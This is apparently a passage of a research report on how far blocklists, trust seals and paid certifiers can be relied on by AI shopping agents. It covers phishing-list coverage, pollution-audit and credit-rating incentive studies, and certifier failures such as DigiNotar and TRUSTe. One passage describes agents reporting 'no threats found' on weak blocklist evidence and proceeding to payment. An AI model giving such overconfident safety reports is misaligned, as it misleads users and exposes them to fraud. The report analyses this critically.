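The study by Lee and colleagues is also the source of the Safe Browsing figures that Wu and colleagues cite in *ScamWorld*. Lee and colleagues collected 286,237 phishing addresses over five months from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which gathers reports from banks, internet providers and security companies. Their software visited each address every 30 minutes until it failed to respond three times in a row. They found 18.4 percent of the addresses on the version of Google's Safe Browsing list that browsers can download.

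The average delay of 4.5 days is misleading because a minority of very slow listings pulled it up. The median was only 5.8 hours. A site that took money at a steady rate for nine days would have collected less than 3 percent of its takings after the median delay, compared with half after the average delay. The larger problem is that the other 81.6 percent of addresses were not on the list.

Half of the phishing sites were also gone within 5.5 hours of appearing in the feed. According to the paper's abstract, 84 percent were offline before Safe Browsing detected them, but Lee and colleagues explain this figure in different ways. In one passage, they compare the sites' lifespans with Google's average detection time of four and a half days, which would mean only that 84 percent went offline within that time. This reading fits their other figures better, since the median listed site stayed online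 for 7.9 hours and the median time to listing was 5.8 hours.

The 18.4 percent for Google may be too low. Attackers often create many addresses for one phishing page, so a comparison of exact addresses can miss a page that a blocklist has recorded under another address. Lee and colleagues do not estimate how much this affected Google's result. Of the seven other blocklists they checked, OpenPhish had the most addresses, at 5.8 percent, and PhishTank surprisingly had none.

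Google has since changed how Chrome uses the list. *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes*, a blog post by the security company KnowBe4, quotes Google's explanation. Browsers had been updating their stored copies every 30 to 60 minutes, while the average malicious site existed for less than 10. Google expected that checking its current list in real time would block 25 percent more phishing attempts. This forecast doesn't measure what share of phishing sites the list contains.

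Google's figure of ten minutes is much shorter than the average lifespan of 54 hours that Lee and colleagues measured. This is probably because Lee and colleagues could only start timing a site once it reached the Working Group's feed, and many sites that last a few minutes never do. If Google's figure is right, an agent that stores a copy of the list and updates it hourly will miss most short-lived sites. A live lookup avoids the delay between updates.

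The harm from a delay in listing depends on when the victims arrive. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues followed phishing attacks from start to finish and found an average of 21 hours between the first and last victim's visit, according to Lee and colleagues' summary. The study's data covered only phishing sites that loaded images or other files from PayPal. For an attack of that length, a listing after 5.8 hours could still protect later victims, but one after 4.5 days would protect nobody.

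An agent can learn a lot from finding a site on a blocklist but very little from not finding it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a site is a phishing site, or odds of 1 to 4. If the list contains 18.4 percent of phishing sites and almost no honest ones, not finding the site there multiplies the odds by about 0.82, which lowers the chance only to 17 percent. That is weak evidence for an agent to rely on when it reports "no threats found" and proceeds to the payment page.

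These studies also measured phishing, in which a page typically imitates a login form to steal passwords. The *ScamWorld* agents were much more careful with passwords than with payments, so the best measurements of blocklists cover the kind of fraud that agents need the least help with. A fake shop may also survive longer than a phishing page, because its customers wait for their parcels before they complain.

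### Sites that hide from scanners

Redirects make phishing sites harder to list. Lee and colleagues found 1,994 groups of phishing addresses that used redirects heavily, and Safe Browsing had detected only 189 of them. It listed redirected addresses after 131 hours on average and direct ones after 68, although the medians were within an hour of each other.

Other phishing pages use scripts to hide their content from scanners. *PhishLang* (2024), which describes an automatic phishing detector, tested how many of the phishing sites found by the detector were covered by browser protections. Safe Browsing initially listed 35 percent of the pages that used one script-based technique. After the researchers reported the missing pages, coverage rose to 73 percent. For a different evasion technique, Microsoft SmartScreen's coverage rose from 18 to 86 percent. These figures depend on the detector having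 identified the sites correctly.

Outside reports therefore made a large difference, which suggests that the raters could recognise many of these pages once somebody pointed them out. Agents could reduce the number of such reports if they leave suspicious sites without reporting them. Developers could make agents report sites automatically, but a fraudster could then run many agents to accuse a competitor, just as one could use false accounts on PhishTank.

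Lee and colleagues also argue that phishing sites survive longer by changing their appearance. Sites that changed more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for those that changed once. But the software visited each site only every half hour, so it could not record 100 changes on a site that lasted less than about 50 hours. Because sites that survive longer have more time to change, the comparison cannot show how much the changes helped them survive.

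### Honest sites on the list

There is much less evidence on false blocks than on missed phishing sites. Lee and colleagues tested only phishing addresses, so their study does not measure how often Safe Browsing blocks a legitimate site. The PhishTank reversals give a rough error rate for a voting system. Voters correctly rejected about 5,300 submissions and at first wrongly labeled 39 as phishing, so roughly 1 in 140 submissions that were not phishing received a false verdict.

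That figure includes only the mistakes that somebody disputed. When voters wrongly condemned eBay, many people could notice the mistake. Moore and Clayton found that voters most often went wrong on obscure banks and credit unions that used a separate domain for online banking, and sometimes misjudged sites in foreign languages. A small shop with a separate domain or a foreign-language site might wait much longer for a correction. Some owners have gone to court over a listing.

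### Costs, delays and who pays for mistakes

The four kinds of rating fail in different ways.

| Rating | What it costs to game | Delay | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | About $19 per five-star vote in the Amazon example, and very little where anyone can post | Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete reviews | Shoppers who buy the promoted product, and honest competitors |
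| Crowd votes on websites | The effort of building up accounts with good voting records | A median of 15 hours on PhishTank in 2007 | Visitors who arrive before the verdict, and owners of wrongly condemned sites |
| Popularity lists | As little as one web request on Alexa, and weeks of sustained effort on Tranco | An honest new shop waits until it has enough visitors | New and small shops, and users of popular hosts that carry fraud |
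| Blocklists | A new domain, or a redirect or script that hides the page | A median of 5.8 hours for the phishing addresses that Safe Browsing listed | Early visitors, visitors to unlisted sites, and owners of wrongly listed sites |

A blocklist entry is a good reason for an agent to stop, because an attacker has to deceive the rater to get an honest site listed. A high star average or a place on a popularity list is a much weaker reason to proceed, since the site's owner can arrange either one. An agent can give an average more weight if it comes from thousands of votes over several years, but few small shops have that many.

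Checking several of these ratings helps less against a new fake shop than it might seem. The shop can buy 20 reviews and an expired domain with a respectable past, and it may not be on any blocklist yet. It would pass all three checks because none of its customers has had time to complain.

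## Field and natural experiments on who pays the certifier

A certifier could catch a fake shop before any customer complains, but it has little reason to check carefully if the shop pays it and can switch to another certifier. No one appears to have tested this by changing who pays website certifiers. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, car inspections, credit ratings and factory inspections, where the way certifiers were chosen or paid changed over time or differed between cases.

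### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

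Under the existing rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. A web certifier that charges less than a real check costs should likewise be suspected of skipping part of it, although a high fee is little evidence of a real check, as TRUSTe's example showed.

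The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
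- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

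| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, for all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke particle readings that the rechecks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for smoke particles, but the rechecks found that 59 percent exceeded it.

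Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest firms, which suggests that a lenient web certifier could also improve without being replaced.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and limiting the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because it seldom threatened to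 close a plant that was slightly over a limit but threatened closure or ordered the plant's power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor under the new rules received it at the same time. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers who rechecked the audits began to collude with auditors.

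Web certifiers face the same conflict of interest, and their scores could cluster in the same way. If agents accepted shops that scored 85 or more, a certifier that gave many shops 85 or 86 would look suspicious. But the shops might have aimed for the cut-off and honestly reached it, so someone would have to recheck a sample of those shops to tell which had happened.

### Car inspections with a rival nearby

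New York State licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to test cars' emissions. It fixes the price of a test, so these businesses can compete by passing more cars but not by charging less. An owner whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to the same business the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the cars' age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. Since 7 percent of cars failed, each extra rival led to a pass for roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times this effect.

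The researchers could not place stations at random, but several comparisons point to leniency as the cause:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.
- For cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, each rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points. For newer cars, the effect was close to zero.
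- Each rival raised the pass rate by 0.29 percentage points at stations in their first year and 0.07 at established ones.

New York audited every station at least once in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, but the threat of these penalties evidently did not remove the pressure to please customers.

A web certifier competes for shops in much the same way, and a new certifier with few customers may have the strongest reason to be lenient. The result for newer cars suggests that giving the certifier less discretion could help prevent this. An agent's developer could ask for facts that others can verify, such as a company's registration number or the outcome of a test order, instead of a general verdict that the shop is trustworthy. However, we can't use an effect measured in car tests to predict how many more bad shops would pass.

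### Credit ratings and the cost of a bad grade

Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay agencies to rate their chance of repaying. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how Fitch's growth affected the two older agencies.

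Moody's and S&P gave higher but less informative ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. In one analysis of S&P's ratings, companies in the riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the safer "investment" grades when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was high.

Shopping for ratings cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all such bonds even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. But Fitch did not enter industries at random, so Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the relationship in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Which agency gains market share may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers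 government ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

Until 1974, S&P charged investors for its bond ratings, while Moody's was already charging issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where its conflict of interest was greater.

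A higher rating can be as accurate as a lower one. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider an issuer's private information only if the issuer pays, and such information might justify a better rating. A paying shop may likewise show a certifier its accounts or supplier contracts. Testing whether the shop's payment corrupts the certificate therefore requires comparing the certifier's verdicts with what later happened to customers.

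The most recent evidence comes from loans that become more expensive when a rating agency downgrades the borrower. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were 26 percent less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more. The pattern held within the same loan over time, so it is not only due to which borrowers chose such contracts. It also continued after S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over earlier inflated ratings.

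If millions of web agents drop a shop as soon as it loses its seal, the loss may ruin the shop, so the shop will press its certifier harder to let it keep the seal. Gradual penalties would reduce this pressure. For example, an agent could lower its spending limit after a minor failure and block the shop only after a serious one.

Herpfer and Maturana also found that the banks that made these loans charged more when the agencies' conflict of interest was greater, while later buyers of the loans allowed for it less. An agent that takes a seal at face value is in the same position as the later buyers.

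### Factory inspections

Clothing brands and other large companies often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on working conditions, and send auditors to check. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

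These are counts of reported violations, and nobody rechecked the factories as the engineers did in Gujarat, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better conditions. But the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment. The finding about returning auditors suggests a separate problem, since they may look for the same faults again or have become friendly with the managers. A web certifier that renews the same shop's seal every year could have this problem even if the shop did not pay it. The result for all-male teams has no obvious counterpart in checks of websites.

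The chance to sell a client other services can also make auditors lenient, according to *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of such studies. A certifier that also sells review software to shops may lose software sales as well as its certification fee when it withdraws a seal.

In *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand relied on the audits, so its employees had a reason to find problems. An AI company that employed its own shop inspectors might get better checks for the same reason, as long as it did not also earn commissions from the shops.

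### Why competition raises standards in one case and lowers them in another

In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to fully reveal a seller's quality. But in New York's car inspections and in corporate credit ratings, more competition was associated with lower standards. The most plausible explanation for the difference is that different people choose the certifier.

In Lizzeri's model, sellers hire the certifier, but they have to hire one whose certificates buyers value, so in effect the buyers choose. In New York, the car's owner chooses the station and the state accepts a pass from any licensed station, so stations gain customers by being lenient. Competition also lowers stations' profits, which may further weaken their honesty, as Strausz's model predicts.

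Bond ratings fall between these cases. Investors can discount ratings from an agency they distrust, but many regulations and contracts depend on the grade itself, so a company benefits from a good grade even if some investors doubt it. Becker and Milbourn contrast bond ratings with analysts' share recommendations, where studies found that competition had good effects. The investors who use those recommendations pay for them indirectly. Share forecasts also prove right or wrong much sooner than a rating on a 20-year bond, so who pays may not be the only reason for the difference.

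For web agents, the effect of competition among certifiers would depend on which seals developers let their agents accept. If agents accept any recognised seal, certifiers are in the same position as New York's inspection stations, and the most lenient one will attract the worst shops. If developers compare certifiers' error rates and stop accepting seals from the worst, honest shops have a reason to pay for a strict certifier, and competition could raise standards even though shops still pay the fees.

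Developers could also pay for the checks themselves, but this creates a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes evidence that ratings can favour the positions of the investors who pay for them, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the bias. A certifier that depended on one AI company might similarly favour that company's retail partners. It might also struggle to get paid, because one agent could store a shop's rating and share it with others. Credit agencies moved from charging readers to charging issuers in the early 1970s, at about the time when cheap photocopying made ratings easy to pass on.

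### The Gujarat remedies for a website certifier

Nobody appears to have applied the Gujarat reforms to a website certifier, so the design below is inferred and its prices are assumed. Suppose 10,000 shops each pay $110 a year for a light check. A proper check, in which the certifier confirms who owns the business, places an order and requests a refund, costs $200.

Under central payment, each shop would pay a fund, which would pay the certifier $200 whether the shop passed or failed. The certifier could then afford the work and would lose nothing by rejecting a shop. An association of AI companies, a consumer body or a public agency could run the fund. Whoever ran it would need rules against favouring its own members or partners.

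Under random assignment, the fund would draw each shop's certifier from those that know the shop's language and local law, and draw a different one every year or two. A fraudster could no longer seek out the one certifier in five that takes bribes. He could still reapply under new company and domain names, and would need five applications on average to draw the corrupt one. A nonrefundable fee would make this expensive, and the fund could check whether the same people were behind several applications. But a good certifier could not win extra business from shops, so the fund would have to send more shops to the accurate certifiers and fewer to the others.

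A separate body that never certified these shops would repeat a random 20 percent of the checks soon after the originals. It would order as an ordinary customer, using different names, bank cards and internet connections, so that the shop could not recognise the inspector and behave better than usual. It would also need to recheck rejected shops to find any that were wrongly blocked.

The earlier bribery example gives a rough idea of the effect. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, each of the five competing certifiers would refuse bribes only up to 18. If a recheck always exposed an undeserved seal, rechecking 20 percent of shops would raise the chance of exposure to 28 percent and the limit to about 50. To make the certifiers refuse a bribe of 90, the fund would have to recheck about 44 percent of shops. It could concentrate the rechecks on new shops, where a fake is more likely.

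**Paying for accuracy.** The fund would pay more to certifiers whose verdicts matched the rechecks and less to the others, keeping the average fee the same. A pass or fail contains less information than a set of pollution readings, so small certifiers would be hard to judge. Suppose a certifier gives the wrong verdict on 5 percent of its shops. If it checks 50 shops and the fund rechecks 10, the fund has a 60 percent chance of finding no mistakes. With 500 shops and 100 rechecks, the chance is less than 1 percent. The fund would have to combine several years of results for small certifiers. It could also hold back part of the fee for a few months, because some fraudulent shops deliver their early orders and cheat later customers.

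| Change | Assumed extra cost per shop per year |
|---|---|
| Central payment for a proper check | $90 |
| Random assignment and administration | $10 |
| Rechecks of one shop in five, at $200 each | $40 |
| Pay for accuracy | None on average |
| Total | $140, on top of the existing $110 |

The scheme would cost $2.5 million a year. The $250 fee would come to 12.5 cents per order for a shop that received 2,000 orders a year from agents, but $5 per order for a shop that received 50. A fee based on sales would cost small shops less, but it would make the fund depend on the largest ones. Certifiers would still receive the same payment for every check.

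Gujarat's legal obligation to submit audits would be the hardest part to copy. The state could close a plant that failed to submit one, yet about 30 percent of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. A website certifier cannot force anyone to take part. If agents still accepted seals from outside the scheme, dishonest shops would buy those. The scheme would therefore work only if the main agents refused outside seals, which would let whoever ran the fund decide which certifiers could do business and, indirectly, which shops agents could use.

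## Case records of certifiers that failed

A shop that gets a certificate too easily has no reason to report the certifier, and its customers cannot tell what the certifier checked. The public record of failed certifiers therefore comes mainly from regulators, investigators and browser makers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted on trust seal failures years after they began. For domain certificates, browser makers now require public records that anyone can check for mistakes, and they can stop trusting a certifier themselves.

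### ControlScan's daily date stamps

ControlScan, an American company, sold seals to websites from October 2005. Every seal displayed the current date, usually next to the word "verified". A shopper who clicked on the Business Background Reviewed seal read, "You can shop in confidence knowing your personal information is safe". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), ControlScan had often checked only the company's address, ownership and domain registration. It gave the Privacy Protected seal to sites that had posted a privacy policy, without reviewing what they did with people's information.

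The date on ControlScan's seals changed every day, but the FTC alleged that the company scanned sites with its two security seals only once a week and never rechecked many sites with the other three.

From about July 2007, a site could fail ControlScan's checks and still get a seal. If a scan found a possible severe vulnerability, the site received the Registered Member seal, which displayed a prize ribbon. Shoppers who clicked on it read that the site was working towards the payment card industry's security standard. The FTC alleged that ControlScan did nothing to check whether this was true and let the site keep the seal indefinitely. ControlScan also gave sites without a privacy policy a Privacy Reviewed seal instead of its Privacy Protected seal.

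An independent lookup would not have helped, because these seals were genuine. ControlScan wrote the text that appeared when a shopper clicked on a seal, and for the Registered Member seal it also linked to its own verification database. An agent that used the database could have confirmed that a failing site held a real seal.

The FTC's case against ControlScan ended in February 2010 with settlements in which nobody admitted breaking the law. ControlScan had to tell its customers about the case and require them to take down the seals. The FTC suspended a $750,000 judgment because the company could not pay, and the founder gave up $102,000 (FTC, 2010).

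### TRUSTe's missing reviews

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every site each year to catch changes such as a new owner, a new business model or a revised privacy policy. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, TRUSTe skipped this review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe kept recertifying sites that described it as a non-profit organisation, although it had become a for-profit company in July 2008.

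TRUSTe (2014) replied that the missed reviews were less than 10 percent of those scheduled and affected only clients with multi-year contracts, and that it had fixed the problem. SecurityWeek quotes TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, as saying that these clients were reviewed when they renewed and that over 90 percent of them had two-year contracts. If so, most of the affected sites went two years between reviews instead of one. Each TRUSTe seal linked to a page on the company's website that confirmed who held the seal and when it expired, but the page could show a seal as valid even if the yearly review had not taken place.

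In 2006, the year the missed reviews began, Edelman published his finding that TRUSTe's members did worse than other sites. He could test the websites but could not see TRUSTe's internal review schedule. The FTC announced its settlement with TRUSTe in November 2014. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in March 2015, TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The order bars the company from misrepresenting its reviews until at least 2035.

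Even the reviews that did take place could be poor. In 2017, New York's Attorney General settled a separate case about TRUSTe's programme for checking children's websites for illegal tracking. In the announcement, which the Madison County Courier reprinted as *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children's Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*, the Attorney General alleged that TRUSTe often left most or all of a customer's children's pages out of its scans, and that it accepted customers' assurances that the tracking software it did find was legal. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to stricter checks. Babel answered that the case concerned the period before the FTC's order, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*.

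Membership of TRUSTe's programme also gave websites some legal protection. MediaPost reports that three companies paid a total of $835,000 over tracking on their children's sites, while Hasbro, a member, paid no fine. Sites therefore had a reason to want the certificate even if no parent ever looked at it.

### DigiNotar's hidden break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues domain certificates. In 2011 an intruder used its servers to issue certificates for domains the intruder did not control, including google.com. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security company Fox-IT's investigation of the attack.

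| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's web servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar's staff repair an automatic test and discover false certificates, and the company cancels those it knows about |
| 28 August | A user in Iran describes a browser warning about Gmail on a Google support forum |
| 3 September | The Dutch government publicly withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
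| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

An attacker who can redirect internet traffic can use a false google.com certificate to pose as Google, and the browser will report a valid encrypted connection. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that one such certificate, signed by DigiNotar, had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. A Gmail user received a warning only because Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. DigiNotar's signature was genuine, so software that checked only the signature would have accepted the certificate.

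DigiNotar's staff had known about the break-in for almost six weeks by then. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) criticizes the company for not telling Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own site. Independent auditors had examined DigiNotar every year, yet *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reports that the company had no antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging.

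Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with logs on the compromised servers. Browser makers therefore had to reject every certificate from DigiNotar, including those of honest websites.

### Public logs and the withdrawal of trust

In 2011 browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities, and each of them could vouch for any website. As ENISA pointed out, an attacker needed to break into only one. Browser makers have since built a system that depends less on an authority's word:

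1. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, publishes what an authority must check before it issues a certificate.
2. The authority sends a preliminary version of each certificate to public logs. The logs use cryptography that makes it possible to detect whether somebody has later removed or changed an entry.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp. The browser looks for these timestamps and rejects a certificate that lacks them.
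4. Domain owners, researchers and rival authorities search the logs for certificates that should not exist.
5. An authority that has broken the rules is expected to explain the mistake in a public incident report.
6. A browser maker that loses confidence in an authority stops accepting some or all of its certificates.

A log lets a domain's owner find a false certificate quickly, but it cannot stop a certifier from issuing one. The owner of a small shop may never check the log.

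### What the logs revealed about Symantec

Symantec, an American security company, was a much larger authority than DigiNotar and issued certificates under brands such as Thawte, GeoTrust and VeriSign. In September 2015, Thawte issued a preliminary EV certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, explain that Google found it in the public logs, where Chrome had required EV certificates to be recorded since January. They published their account four days after Thawte issued the certificate.

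Symantec said that its staff had created the certificate for internal tests and that users were never at risk, according to SecurityWeek. It reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work." Loeb (2015) gives later counts of 164 certificates covering 76 domains and another 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Mozilla dates the practice back to April 2009, so it continued for more than five years before Chrome's logging rule and less than nine months after it. This is a single case, but it suggests that the logs helped expose the practice.

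A more serious problem became public in January 2017, when a message in a Mozilla discussion group pointed out other questionable certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), an investigation found that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about security weaknesses at these organisations. Google decided it could no longer trust any certificate from Symantec's existing system.

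In March 2017, Google first proposed that Chrome begin rejecting older Symantec certificates that June, according to a summary by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security research group. After a long public debate, Google agreed to a slower plan. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the riskiest. That October, it rejected the rest, apart from a few issued by independently run organisations. Symantec meanwhile sold its certificate business to another certificate authority, DigiCert.

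### Entrust and a gentler removal

Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost Google's trust in 2024 without any known break-in. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes persistent problems dating back to 2020, which had also brought Entrust into conflict with Mozilla. The Hacker News' *Google to Block Entrust Certificates in Chrome Starting November 2024* (2024) quotes Google as saying that a pattern in Entrust's public incident reports had "eroded confidence in their competence, reliability, and integrity". Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, replied that the events had "no security implications" and that customers' certificates were secure, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

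Wilkinson's statement and Google's decision are compatible. Google did not need to find a victim, because an authority that repeatedly breaks the rules and is slow to correct its mistakes may handle a real attack badly too.

*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) gave website owners more than four months' notice that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, and Google later moved the deadline from 1 to 12 November. Chrome continued to accept existing Entrust certificates until they expired. It distinguished new certificates from existing ones by the timestamps from public logs, because a certificate authority can backdate a certificate but cannot get a log to sign an earlier timestamp.

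### Why domain control is easier to check

An authority can test whether an applicant controls a domain by asking the applicant to place a random number at a particular address on the site, then checking that it is there. The domain's owner knows which certificates are genuine because the owner ordered them, so Google could recognise a false google.com certificate as soon as it saw the entry in the log.

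Nobody has the same knowledge of a shop's honesty. If a certifier publicly logged a television shop as trustworthy, neither the shop's competitors nor a browser maker could immediately tell whether the entry was wrong.

A public log of trust seals could still record each shop's name and domain, the checks the certifier made, the date of each check and the date the next one was due. With such a log, an outsider could have spotted TRUSTe's missing reviews as soon as they were overdue. For ControlScan, the log would have shown that the seal's date changed seven times for every scan. It could not show whether a certifier had been too lenient, so somebody would still have to recheck a sample of shops.

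### The allegations against Delve

A recent dispute concerns certificates that businesses use to judge one another's security. Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sold software that helped companies obtain certificates under the ISO 27001 security standard and SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses how a company protects data. It promised that AI agents would shorten the process from months to days. In January 2026, one of its founders said it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

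In March 2026 an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company Delve had produced false evidence and written auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver also alleged that the auditors approved the resulting reports without proper checks and that Delve told clients they complied fully when it had skipped major requirements. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that Delve denied fabricating audit reports, that its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations misleading, and that a Delve employee later gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos.

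WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo. Auditors often use templates, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Identical text in sections that should describe tests at a particular company would be more damaging. WeMoral adds that Kaushik described the source as a hacker, that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and that a class action followed. Neither Y Combinator's decision nor the lawsuit proves the allegations.

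If the allegations against Delve are true, some companies trusted suppliers with their data because of checks that never happened. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on the certificates. A web agent that treats a SOC 2 badge as proof of security would expose its user to the same risk, because the badge does not show who gathered the evidence or whether the auditor tested it.

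### Who discovers a failure

| Case | How it became public | Time from start of failure to publication |
|---|---|---|
| ControlScan | FTC case | Up to 4 years and 4 months |
| TRUSTe's missed reviews | FTC case | About 8 years |
| DigiNotar | A Gmail user's browser warning | 7 weeks after the first false certificate |
| Symantec's test certificates | Google's search of public logs | More than 6 years |
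| Entrust | Public incident reports | Problems since 2020, distrusted by Google in 2024 |
| Delve (alleged) | An anonymous accuser | At most about 3 years |

Outsiders exposed most of these failures, partly because the certifiers' paying customers had little to gain from exposing them. A site with an undeserved ControlScan seal, for example, benefited from the weak checks. DigiNotar discovered its own problem within nine days but had a business reason to keep it quiet. The people harmed in the meantime were mostly Gmail users in Iran, who had not chosen DigiNotar and probably had not heard of it.

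Failures that a certifier finds and repairs quietly seldom enter the public record, so these cases probably exaggerate the share that outsiders discover. Comodo, another certificate authority, suffered a similar attack a few months before DigiNotar. Mozilla says that Comodo detected and contained the false certificates and reported them immediately, and Mozilla did not remove Comodo from its list of trusted authorities. If browser makers are lenient when authorities report their mistakes promptly, authorities have a reason to do so. But ENISA estimated that Comodo had about a quarter of the market, so the disruption from removing it may also have protected it.

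The cases cannot show how often certifiers fail. Two known break-ins among about 600 authorities in 2011 would be a rate of one in 300, but that count leaves out any authority that never noticed an intruder. Better records also make an industry look worse, because they reveal more mistakes. Seal certifiers have no public logs, so the small number of known cases among them is weak evidence that they rarely fail. The only failure rate in these records is TRUSTe's own figure of less than 10 percent, which counts a review that omitted the children's pages as completed.

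### The cost of removing a large certifier

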